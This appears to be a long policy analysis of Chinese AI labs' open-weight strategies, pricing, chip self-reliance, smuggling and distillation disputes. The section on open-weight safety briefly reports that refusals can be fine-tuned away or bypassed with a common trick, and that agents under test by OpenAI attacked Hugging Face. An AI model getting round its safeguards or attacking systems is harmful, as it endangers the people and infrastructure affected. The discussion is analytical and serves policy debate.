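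His rule for a reasonable profit is that DeepSeek sets its prices so that new hardware pays for itself in ten months. He put the total return at about six times the hardware's cost, which would fit hardware that lasts five years. He also said that customers would use about as much if he doubled the price. A company that wanted the highest possible profit would therefore charge more.

Six times the cost of the hardware is still a comfortable margin, though that margin also has to pay for research. Liang's claim about demand is probably truer of the whole market than of DeepSeek, whose customers could switch to Kimi or GLM. But if his figures are right, he is giving up some money by not raising his price. He said outside companies hosting DeepSeek's models, whose costs are higher, cannot make a profit at his price. They would undercut him only if he charged something like a hundred times his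 costs.

Liang also told the investors that in the long run "there won't be windfall profits" for model makers. Many companies can build similar models, so they will differ only in cost and timing, and he expects three or four serious Chinese competitors to remain. If this forecast is right, competition will make AI cheap whatever Liang wants, and most of the gains will go to its users. American labs that seek trillion-dollar valuations are asking investors to bet on nearly the opposite.

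Products are a by-product for Liang, who said DeepSeek was pursuing AGI as its only main goal. He described the way there as a staircase:

1. **Reasoning.** In 2025 models learned to work through a problem step by step.
2. **Agents.** In 2026 they are learning to carry out tasks on a computer.
3. **Continual learning.** A model would learn on the job as an employee does, so that users did not have to explain everything again for each task. Liang said nobody had found a method that works.
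4. **Self-improvement.** A model that can learn this way could develop its own successor. Liang expects a gradual process with no critical point, though progress might stop being linear.
5. **Robots.** These come last, because most people's needs are physical.

He said the next model should be useful to DeepSeek before it is useful to anyone else, because it would help build the one after it. Amodei wants to slow down this same loop. If DeepSeek published such a model, everyone could study it, but the lab with the most chips could run the most copies and would gain the most.

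According to ChinaTalk, the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours. Investors may not have asked about them, but DeepSeek's 2024 mission statement did not mention safety either. However, Gizmodo reported in 2025 that Chen Deli, a senior researcher at the company, viewed AI's possible impact on society negatively.

### How the other Chinese labs differ

Liang told the investors that Zhipu also publishes its models but seems to do so because it has to, whereas DeepSeek had always intended to. Liang was talking about a competitor, so this is weak evidence. Zhipu describes its own aim as AGI that benefits humanity, much as OpenAI does. Its co-founder Tang Jie has also talked about catching up. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that he told Musk on X in June 2026 that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year.

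Zhipu differs from DeepSeek in two other ways. In May 2024 it was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge made in Seoul to define the risks at which a company would stop developing or deploying a model. It has also offered to help governments, including Malaysia's, build national AI systems. This form of diffusion would make a country less dependent on foreign companies, though it might still depend on Zhipu for updates.

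In a Chinese interview in early 2024, Moonshot's Yang Zhilin argued that closed models would end up better because they would attract talent and money. He thought a company with a leading model would have little reason to publish it, while one that had fallen behind might. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2 in July 2025. Yang may have changed his mind by then, or Moonshot may have fallen behind. Later that year, the company gave a more idealistic reason in an online Q&A, saying that the pursuit of AGI should unite people rather than divide them.

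MiniMax's slogan is "Intelligence with Everyone". Its founder Yan Junjie told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that no single organisation would monopolise AI, partly because companies train their models towards different goals. He said AGI should belong to AI companies and their users together. Yan was describing a market with several competing suppliers, whose models could be closed.

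Alibaba's version of this picture is the most commercial. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and the goal was superintelligence that improves itself. He wanted Qwen to become the Android of the AI era. Google gives Android away and earns money from the services around it, and Alibaba could do the same by selling computing power to people who use Qwen. In the same speech, Wu predicted that the world might end up with only five or six very large cloud platforms. Most people would then run the model on a handful of companies' computers, even though anyone could have a copy.

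The Chinese government probably did not plan this openness. Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* argues that AI was a fringe issue for Beijing until DeepSeek became famous, and that companies probably chose openness themselves to catch up with American labs and win market share quickly. That would explain why the labs all release open models but have such different ideas about what openness is for.

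### A DeepSeek engineer's two futures

Liu Shengyu, an engineer who worked on DeepSeek's V4.1 models, made the most forceful Chinese argument for diffusion in a long WeChat post on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published his essay on pacing. Choi reports in *"앤스로픽, 핵무기 가진 히틀러" 中 딥시크 개발자 경고* that Liu began with his job of writing operators, the basic calculations that a chip performs. In about a year, he wrote, AI had gone from finding documents and bugs for him to reading the code and improving the operators by itself.

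Liu saw two possible futures. In one, AI makes production so abundant that people live much better under communism. The other resembles *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game about a city where corporations have most of the power. According to SBS's summary of the post, *중 딥시크 개발자 "앤트로픽의 AI 장악은 히틀러의 원자탄 선점"*, a few technology companies would control most resources in that world. A tiny group would use the best AI, everyone else would have only a weak version, and moving up in society would get harder and harder.

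Liu therefore wanted the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make it so. He wrote that Anthropic controlling AGI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, a comparison he admitted was exaggerated. The post drew more than 100,000 views in two days. On 15 September he added that it was his personal opinion, not DeepSeek's, and that he had not written it to criticise Anthropic. He also said he stayed at DeepSeek partly because it publishes its research, according to ABC Color's *Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración* (2026).

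Liu's argument does not depend on the comparison to Hitler. Even a well-meaning company that alone controls the best AI decides who may use it and at what price, and its next owner may be less well-meaning. Amodei partly agrees, since he lists AI companies among the actors he fears. He wants laws and outside evaluators to restrain them, while Liu wants no company to have exclusive control.

That world requires the open model to be about as good as the best closed one. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), an investor predicted that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of companies' requests and leave the rest to labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Most users would be happy with that, but the remaining 5 percent might include designing the next AI or finding flaws in other countries' software, so a few firms could still become as powerful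 as Liu fears.

Liu also wrote that even if he quit or sabotaged DeepSeek's training, other companies' models would keep improving, so he had no choice but to join a cruel arms race. Amodei gives a similar reason for not stopping. A lab that aims for diffusion therefore still has to race, because its open models must keep up with competitors' models to be worth releasing.

### Is an open model a public good?

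In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be stopped from using. Street lighting is a common example. Whether AI fits this definition depends on the part of the system.

| | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can someone shut others out? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights a lab keeps secret | No | Yes |
| Published weights with a free licence | No | No |
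| Published weights with a restrictive licence | No | Partly, through the courts |
| A model on a company's servers | Yes, when the servers are full | Yes, one user at a time |
| The chips that run the model | Yes | Yes, through prices or export rules |

Published weights with a free licence fully meet the definition of a public good. Millions of people can download the same file, and the lab cannot take it back. But the lab decides whether to publish each new model, and the models people already have will be outdated within a year or so. Whether AGI becomes a public good therefore depends on the lab's future decisions, which is why Liang's promise to publish the strongest model matters more than any single release.

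The chips are an ordinary private good, and large models need a lot of them. White writes in *Eight Days in China* that DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Models like this use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small share of the parameters works on each token. That saves computing time, but the server must still keep all the parameters in memory. Engineers usually store each parameter in 8 or 16 bits and can compress it to 4 bits with some loss of quality. A standard server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, or 141 per chip.

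| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | Eight-chip servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1,000 GB | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 16 | 2,000 GB | 2 |
| 1.6 trillion | 4 | 800 GB | 1 |
| 1.6 trillion | 8 | 1,600 GB | 2 |
| 1.6 trillion | 16 | 3,200 GB | 3 |

These are minimums, because the server also needs memory for the conversations it is handling. At 8 bits, a trillion-parameter model leaves only 128 gigabytes for those conversations.

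One such server cost very roughly $300,000 to buy in 2025. Renting one at an assumed $3 per chip per hour costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year. A company with 1,000 employees would pay about $17.50 a month per employee, close to the price of a chatbot subscription. A university, a hospital or a government department could also afford it. But one server might not be enough if all the employees used agents all day.

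A household could run a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, slowly and for one person, on two of the desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory that Apple sold in 2025 for about $9,500 each. The pair would cost about $19,000, or around seven years of India's economic output per person. Most people who want to run a model at home will use a much smaller one, and in Liu's bad future most people have only weak AI.

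Even those who can afford a server often have no reason to buy one. If a hosting company charges $1 per million tokens (another assumption), $24 buys 24 million tokens. A customer who rented the server for $24 an hour would have to produce almost 6,700 tokens a second to match that price, and one person reading the answers uses a few dozen a second. Hosting companies can fill a server because they have thousands of customers, so most people will use an open model as they use a closed one, by paying someone else to run it.

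Published weights are still valuable to these people, mainly as insurance. If DeepSeek raised its prices steeply, another company could offer the same model for less. If it went bankrupt or Beijing ordered it to stop serving foreigners, users could move to another host. When Anthropic shelved Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers had no such option. But a country that cannot buy advanced chips, or rent them abroad, may be unable to run the weights.

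Companies usually supply too little of a public good because they can't charge the people who benefit, so governments often pay for it with taxes, as they do for street lighting. Chinese labs have so far given models away although they aren't public bodies, and one simple explanation is that the models cost them little to build. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) notes that DeepSeek reported a training cost of $294,000 for R1. That figure covers only the last stage of training, and the base model cost several million dollars more. Distillation may also have saved Chinese labs some money.

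AGI will probably cost far more to develop than R1 did, and someone will have to pay for giving it away. Liang says openness doesn't lose him sales, because outside hosts can't run his models as cheaply as he can. This reasoning works for the lab with the lowest running costs. If Zhipu or Moonshot published a model that DeepSeek or Alibaba could host for less, the company that paid for the training might earn the least from it.

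### Xi Jinping's international public good

Xi Jinping used almost the same term as the economists when he called AI an "international public good" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Arab48's *مهندس في "ديب سيك" يحذر من احتكار الذكاء الاصطناعي المتقدم* (2026) reports that he called for open source, international cooperation and shared benefits. He also rejected stretching the idea of national security to keep the technology from other countries, a remark plainly aimed at American export controls. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed at the same conference a year earlier, was launched alongside the speech.

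Xi's phrase is diplomatic language. In 2020 he promised that a Chinese Covid vaccine would be a global public good, and China then sold most of the doses it sent abroad. The doses helped the countries that bought them, but a dose given to one person cannot be used by anyone else. A vaccine's recipe could be a public good, as a model's weights can, while the doses are more like chips. When Xi speaks of sharing AI, he could mean free models, but he could also mean Chinese data centres, training courses or loans, which a government can withdraw.

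Xi also wants AI to remain under human control, with laws, monitoring and early-warning systems. A government can monitor models on a company's servers, but not the copies that people run on their own machines. Openness and control are easy to combine while open models are fairly harmless, but much harder to combine once one of them can break into a power grid.

ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* asks whether Xi's commitment to open source will hold, and whether Beijing can catch a Chinese model as capable as Mythos before its maker publishes the weights. It considers whether Beijing might let the labs publish what they like, restrict such a model to selected users or nationalise the labs. If Xi thinks of AI in terms of the salt and iron debates he mentioned in his speech, he has not ruled out a state monopoly. In those debates, held in 81 BC, officials and scholars at the Han court argued about whether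 the state should keep its monopolies on both goods.

### Could a model be too dangerous to publish?

The main safety objection to open weights is that the lab loses control over how people use them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, add classifiers that block dangerous answers and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the classifiers and has no account to close. A little more training can also remove the model's tendency to refuse, which it learned late in training. In 2023 the researchers Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this to Meta's largest Llama 2 model for less than $200. For the DeepSeek model in Anthropic's *2028* paper, a common trick was usually enough to get past the refusals.

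Defenders of open weights answer that safeguards also block people with legitimate requests. When Hugging Face wanted to analyse the July 2026 attack on its systems, closed models refused to help, so it used Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Safeguards against attackers often block their victims too, because a request to explain an intruder's code looks a lot like a request to write it. Hugging Face could use the open model without having to convince anyone that it was the victim. The attack had come from agents that OpenAI was testing, so keeping models closed had not prevented it.

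This is one case, and closed labs could fix part of the problem by checking who their customers are and lifting restrictions for security teams. That takes time, which a company under attack may not have, and it lets American firms decide which foreign hospitals or ministries count as legitimate defenders. But attackers can also download GLM-5.2, so whether publishing it helps defenders more depends on who makes better use of it. A large company can use it to find and repair flaws in its own software before anyone else finds them, but a small town's water utility probably won't.

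The gap between open and closed models gives defenders some protection. AISI found that open models trail closed ones by months in hacking, so a security team can use a stronger closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers have an unrestricted model that is equally capable. As Chinese labs approach the frontier, they come closer to offering everyone the best AI, but this protection shrinks because there is less time to prepare.

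A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the danger of misuse gives the United States and China a reason to work together on open models. It notes that Anthropic's main stated concern about these models is now safety rather than the theft of intellectual property. Both governments say they want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and they could agree on tests that every lab must run before publishing a model. Such an agreement would have to cover American open models as well, since attackers could use models from either country.

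Biology is the hardest case for open release because software companies can send out a fix within days, but people stay vulnerable to a new virus until someone has developed, made and distributed a vaccine. Easier access to biological knowledge therefore helps attackers more than defenders. A lab that publishes a model that is good at hacking could still reasonably withhold one that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Liang's promise to publish even the strongest model makes no exception for models that could do this.

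## Catching up and ending dependence on US technology

An open model is useful only while it is good enough to compete with closed ones. Chinese labs that want everyone to have advanced AI must therefore keep up with American companies that have far more computing power. These labs also rely on American chips, which the US government can withhold. People often treat keeping up and ending that reliance as a single aim, and sometimes include taking the lead in it.

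Catch-up means narrowing the distance to the leader, and overtaking means having the best model. Self-reliance means being able to build and run AI without technology that a foreign government can withhold, even if it is worse than foreign AI. A company can succeed at one of these and fail at another. DeepSeek came close to the best American models with V3 in December 2024, but trained it on about 2,000 Nvidia chips. iFlytek, a Chinese speech-technology company under American sanctions, says it trains its Spark models entirely on Chinese chips, but those models rarely appear near the top of international rankings.

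Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, sold more smartphones than any other company in the second quarter of 2020, while it still depended on US technology. Its best phone chips came from a Taiwanese manufacturer that used American equipment. Washington cut off the supply that September, and Huawei's phone sales then collapsed.

Trying to end dependence on US technology can also delay catching up. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's next model was late because the lab had tried to train it on Huawei chips. Most of the output of DeepSeek's models still came from Western hardware.

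### What Liang says about the gap

Liang spoke about all three aims in the leaked, unconfirmed investor talk of May 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Chinese outlets including Yicai also reported that he described a reliance on Nvidia and a persistent lag behind the United States.

Liang Wenfeng's figures for China's lag behind the US vary within a few sentences. In the annotated English version by Wu (2026), *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, he says China might be 12 months behind, or 12 to 18, or six to 12, and then sums this up as two years. He says DeepSeek has so far been one to two years behind with a twentieth of America's compute, and he wants to narrow the gap to six months, or even three, with a larger fraction of the compute.

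By independent measurements, the best public Chinese models are already about half a year behind, so by that measure the first target has been met. Liang's figures may be larger because he was comparing DeepSeek with the models American labs keep in-house, or judging by more than test scores. His figures deserve some weight, since a founder who is raising money has a reason to understate the gap.

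The claim about compute depends heavily on which estimate of the lag is right, because methods improve every year and a team that waits needs less compute to reach the same level. The table shows the compute a follower would need, as a share of the leader's, if it learned all the field's new methods in the meantime. It uses two estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite, one for the first stage of training and one for the whole process.

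| Months behind | Compute needed if efficiency triples each year | Compute needed if it grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 56% |
| 6 | 58% | 32% |
| 12 | 33% | 10% |
| 24 | 11% | 1% |

A twentieth is 5 percent. If DeepSeek was 12 months behind, that is between a seventh and a half of the compute an ordinary follower would have used. If it was 24 months behind, it is between half and five times as much as an ordinary follower would have used. Liang also didn't say whether he meant the compute for one training run or all the compute a lab owns.

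On the same assumptions, DeepSeek would need about 9 to 16 percent of the leader's compute to narrow the gap from 12 months to six, even if it kept its edge in efficiency. That is two to three times its present share. DeepSeek had just raised more than 50 billion yuan, but Liang said its buyers would have done an excellent job if they managed to spend 20 billion on chips that year, because so few were available at a reasonable price.

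He also told investors that every difference between the two countries, including talent, comes down to compute, since researchers with fewer chips run fewer experiments and learn less. Later in the talk he contradicted this, saying, in The Low Down's translation, that the gap in the last stages of training was mainly in high-quality data labelled by experts, and that time was a bigger constraint than money or chips. American labs had started earlier, he said, and Chinese labs had worked on it seriously for only about half a year.

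Other Chinese lab leaders have also worried in public. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* is an abridged translation of a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in Beijing in January 2026. Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap with the United States might be widening, despite the excitement about Chinese open models. On the separate question of overtaking, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, put the chance of a Chinese company taking the lead within three to five years at 20 percent at most. He said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, whereas OpenAI could devote a great deal to research on the next generation.

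### Four Huawei chips for one of Nvidia's

Liang was more hopeful about self-reliance. He said four Huawei chips equal one of Nvidia's, without naming the models or the task. He also said Huawei's 950 supernode, which links many chips into one large machine, could fully replace Nvidia's comparable systems in performance and price. Both statements can be true if the supernode contains enough chips, though it would probably use more electricity and floor space.

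The ratio is a bigger problem for the factories, which have to make four chips to replace one. Liang considered production capacity the only serious obstacle left. He expected it to hold China back until about 2028 and thought the problem might be gone in five years. Anthropic is far more pessimistic about Chinese production, and its *2028* paper adds that China cannot mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need.

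Huawei's managers have sounded more confident than Liang, whose company, DeepSeek, is a Huawei customer. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about advanced chips, and that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies in the effort. That August, according to Geopolitechs, a Huawei board member said that Chinese hardware companies should already be able to largely overcome the American restrictions. Nine months later Liang was still complaining about capacity, even though he has a reason to be polite about Huawei, which he called DeepSeek's main partner.

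Software used to be another obstacle. Most AI programmers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, and their code doesn't run on other chips without a lot of work. DeepSeek wrote its own tool, TileLang, which translates a model's calculations into instructions for the chip. Liang said V3 therefore ran on Nvidia's hardware but barely used its software, and that dependence on CUDA was falling quickly because AI can now write much of the code needed to switch. He expected the Chinese alternative to be proven within a year.

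According to ChinaTalk, Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips. If four of these match one Nvidia chip, the allocation would be equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips. That is about twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3, but xAI had about 100,000 Nvidia chips in one data centre in 2024.

Larger Chinese internet companies got more of the Ascend chips. According to an unconfirmed transcript, Liang said that they needed them more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could “acquire some noncompliant chips”. He presumably meant chips that American rules keep out of China, but he could have meant Chinese rules, since Beijing has also discouraged purchases of some Nvidia chips. He reportedly added that DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support the domestic hardware industry.

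If the account is accurate, DeepSeek was paying to become self-reliant before it had to. But a company without patriotic aims might do the same, since a second supplier would help protect it against a crackdown on smuggling and Beijing would approve of the purchase.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Anthropic argues that Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones through access to restricted American chips and distillation of American models. Some of the chips are smuggled into China. Its *2028* paper cites a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If an eight-chip server costs $300,000 to $500,000, that is about 40,000 to 67,000 chips. At Liang's exchange rate, Huawei would have to supply at least 160,000 of its own chips to replace them, ten times DeepSeek's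 allocation. The charges are only allegations, but they suggest how much smuggling could matter.

Anthropic also cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model as of spring 2026 on American chips banned from sale to China.

The second way to get chips is to rent them. According to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This was legal when Anthropic published its paper, because the export rules covered chip sales but not remote use. Washington narrowed this gap with its licensing rule in November. Critics who call both practices evasion therefore equate a crime with something that was legal until recently.

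American chips help Chinese labs catch up but also keep them dependent on US technology. Liang said Chinese chips would struggle to replace Nvidia's if companies could buy both, and that everyone uses the domestic ones because they have no choice. Engineers find faults as they use the domestic chips, and Huawei fixes them, so the next buyer gets a better product. Cutting off the remaining American supply would slow Chinese model development now but give Huawei more customers.

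In his ChinAI newsletter, Jeffrey Ding counts faster Chinese chip development among the drawbacks of export controls. Anthropic answers that Beijing launched its main chip programmes, including Made in China 2025, years before the controls, and that these programmes have achieved little. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the benefit of importing American chips “huge, really huge” and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency.

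That executive wants chips for his own company, so he has a stake in the industrial policy he is commenting on. The Chinese government seems to disagree with him, since it tried to protect domestic producers by telling companies to hold off on buying Nvidia's H200. Ding's objection also depends on timing. If Liang is right about the chip shortage, controls would lose much of their effect by about 2031.

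### The distillation dispute

Distilling a rival's model replaces some of the work of human experts. This appeals to Chinese labs because, as Liang told his investors, expert labelling costs as much in China as in America, and DeepSeek could afford less of it than American labs. About half of its core researchers were labelling data themselves. These remarks suggest that DeepSeek had a motive to distill but don't show that it did.

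According to testimony by Mahmood, OpenAI sent a memo to a congressional committee in February 2026 accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using “sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines” to extract its models' capabilities. The same month, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which Toner (2026) cites in Senate testimony. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed roughly 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

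The American government followed in April, when the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that distillation let foreign companies release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September The Korea Times reported a different accusation from Anthropic, that DeepSeek and Moonshot were passing some of their users' requests to Claude.

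On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of interactions since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. They thought the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies called such distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

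The published numbers aren't enough to settle that last claim. If Claude's answers averaged 1,000 tokens, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would come to 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in the first stage, about 900 times as many. But the last stages of training use far less data, and a small set of excellent examples can make a big difference. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a modest addition even then, while MiniMax's 13 million could be very useful. Anthropic could count only exchanges from the accounts it had caught, and its numbers don't include what the companies may have taken from OpenAI or Google.

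Distillation also can't explain everything Chinese labs have done. It copies how a model behaves, and nobody can learn from Claude's answers how to design a chip compiler or run a huge model cheaply. DeepSeek published its own methods for both. If American defences against distillation hold, they will allow a fairer test of the agencies' claim. If the claim is right, Chinese models should then improve noticeably more slowly, especially in the skills that distillers targeted. If they don't, distillation was only a supplement. New chip restrictions would make the result harder to judge because they would also slow the labs. They could weaken distillation directly too, since, as Anthropic notes, a lab needs a minimum of compute to use what it collects.

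The Chinese government replied that many AI companies distill and accused the United States of seeking a “monopoly of the AI industry”, according to The Korea Times. Distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge that the companies used fraudulent accounts. Just Security objects to the false identities and the deliberate evasion of defences, not to distillation itself. It argues for government action because of the risk that extracted capabilities end up with the Chinese military.

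Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher who writes the Interconnects newsletter, worries about how broad the charge is. In an essay that Ding recommends, he explains how Anthropic's language could hurt the American AI industry. American start-ups and universities also train models on the outputs of other companies' models, sometimes in violation of the terms of service. If Congress banned "distillation attacks", as Anthropic suggests, without making fraud part of the definition, it could outlaw much of this work. The largest labs would gain most from such a law because they have enough data of their own.

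Ding doubts that Chinese labs depend on distillation as much as Anthropic believes. He also questions whether Anthropic is the right company to complain, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated about half a million books. His point about consistency is fair, because Anthropic trained on writers' work without their consent and now objects when others train on Claude. But this criticism has no bearing on whether the Chinese companies used false accounts or how much they gained.

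Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that Washington had worked hard to control the inputs to AI, especially chips, and was now finding that it might have to treat the outputs as a form of technology transfer too. Outputs are harder to control because an American lab earns its money by selling them to as many people as possible. Distillation, like smuggled chips, can keep the Chinese labs close to the frontier only as long as an American company is ahead of them and they can get its products.

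### Is openness a follower's strategy?

A sceptic can explain the Chinese labs' open models by self-interest alone. Publishing weights gives a trailing company three advantages. First, it wins users who would never have signed a contract with an unknown Chinese firm. A German bank, for instance, may refuse to send customer data to Hangzhou but be willing to run a DeepSeek model on its own computers. Second, outside developers find bugs, adapt the model to new chips and build tools for it without being paid. Third, free models make it harder for the leader to charge high prices, which leaves it less money for research.

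A lab that is behind gives up little revenue by publishing its model weights. Suppose it sells 100 trillion tokens a month, slightly more than DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled on OpenRouter in thirty days. Customers can easily switch to similar models, so keeping the weights secret might let it charge only 10 cents more per million tokens, or $10 million a month. If it had the best model in the world and could charge $5 more, secrecy would bring in $500 million a month. A lab that opened its models for commercial reasons should therefore close them when it takes the lead, or even earlier, once it has enough users. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot said much the same in 2024. Labs do change course, as Meta did when it kept its new model closed after years of publishing its models.

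The argument doesn't apply to every follower, since ByteDance keeps its main model closed although it isn't ahead of OpenAI or Anthropic. It already has hundreds of millions of users, so it needs free publicity less. Openness seems to suit followers that lack a way to reach customers.

Liang gave investors several reasons for DeepSeek's openness. He said it does not reduce the company's sales, and that he was happy to help competitors, including Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, because DeepSeek lost nothing by it. He also argued that a company that tries to take more will be beaten by one willing to take less. He called this restraint a strategy, so by his own account openness is at least partly a way to win.

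Some of these reasons would still hold if DeepSeek took the lead. Researchers would still like to publish, and DeepSeek might still run its models more cheaply than anyone else. But Liang's main example when he argued that secrecy is useless was ByteDance, which is also a follower. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models closed and charge much more for them.

Liang's best answer is that no lead lasts. He told investors that Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI was certainly temporary. If a lead lasts only a few months, even the leader gains little by keeping its models secret. This answer is weaker if AI starts to improve itself, which Liang also expects, because the leader might then keep its advantage much longer and would give up far more by publishing its best model.

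If DeepSeek built the best model in the world and published it at once, that would be strong evidence of its commitment to openness. No Chinese lab has led overall, so nobody has observed this. Smaller tests will probably come first, because a lab may lead in programming or mathematics before it leads in general. If another company learned to host DeepSeek's models for less than DeepSeek does, Liang's claim that DeepSeek loses nothing by being open would be false. Liang also promised that DeepSeek does not keep a better version for itself, and researchers can partly check this by comparing answers from its service with answers from the downloaded weights.

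If a lab closed its models after taking the lead, this would fit the sceptic's account but wouldn't prove it, because the government might have ordered the change or the lab might have decided that the model was too dangerous to publish. The sceptic's case would be stronger if the lab also kept harmless models closed and raised its prices.

### Independence from whom?

If Chinese labs stopped needing American technology, the American government could no longer cut them off, but they would depend more on Huawei. Huawei would also compete with the labs that bought its chips, because it runs a cloud business and develops its own Pangu models. Chips are scarce, and Huawei has already allocated fewer to DeepSeek than to bigger companies. Beijing would also gain influence. SemiAnalysis believes the Chinese government wants to control the hardware that China's AI runs on, as it controls the country's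 internet.

Other countries could benefit if China became a second supplier of advanced AI chips. Today almost all of the best AI chips are American designs, so the US government can deny them to nearly anyone. A country in a dispute with one government could then buy from the other. Huawei says it intends to supply AI computing around the world as well as in China, and plans three new series of Ascend chips over three years.

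A second supplier helps only if customers can switch. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* explains that Huawei designs its chips, operating system and maintenance software to work best together, though customers can use them separately. Huawei has also made much of its AI software open source. If DeepSeek's tools or AI-written code make it easy to move models between makes of chip, buyers will be less tied to either supplier.

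Governments could still force countries to choose between Nvidia and Huawei. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export rules, so a country that buys from Huawei may risk its access to Nvidia. A country that chose Huawei and wrote its public services for Huawei's software alone would depend on Beijing as much as it once did on Washington. Few countries face that choice yet, because Huawei can't make enough chips even for its customers in China.

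## What the Chinese labs' conduct supports

DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba have all published model weights, but they differ in which models they publish, how soon and on what terms. ByteDance, by contrast, keeps its main model closed.

The table applies the five tests of conduct to what the labs had done by early December 2026. The mark "Commerce" means an ordinary business in the same position would probably have done the same, so a lab with that mark may still be sincere.

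| Lab | Who may use the best model | Delay before release | Rivals' access | Money and compute | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Diffusion, weakly | Commerce | Diffusion, weakly | Bid for leadership | Diffusion |
| Zhipu | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce | Catch-up | Commerce |
| Moonshot | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce | Catch-up | Commerce |
| MiniMax | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce | Catch-up | Commerce |
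| Alibaba | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce |
| ByteDance | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce |

### Which flagship models are open

The labs usually sell access to a new model first and publish the weights days later.

| Model | Lab | On sale in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | 13 June | Within two weeks |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 3 August | 12 August |
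| V4.1-Flash-1017 | DeepSeek | 17 October | Within three days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 23 October | 4 November |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 16 November | Closed |
| M4 | MiniMax | 3 December | Promised within weeks |

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that Chinese labs seemed to be moving away from open source and keeping their best models proprietary. At the time this was true of ByteDance and of Alibaba, which had never released the weights of a model from its top Max class. Alibaba later did so for the first time with Qwen3.8-Max, according to 凤凰网's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026).

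Over the next six months the claim was mostly wrong. Four of the five labs released a flagship with open weights, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index in late November. Since then the claim has looked more accurate. Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that Alibaba is keeping its newest flagship closed, and in December DeepSeek set conditions for publishing its most capable models. Alibaba still releases smaller models with open weights, including one from the Qwen4 family on 4 December.

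Sceptics argue that a lab publishes its models while it is behind and closes them once it leads or has enough users. Alibaba was not clearly ahead when it closed Qwen4-Max. On DeepSWE, a programming test, the labs' own reported scores are 77.0 for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, 75.7 for Qwen4-Max, 75.5 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 74.2 for Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore published models that they believed were better at programming than a leading American one, while Alibaba closed a model that scored about the same.

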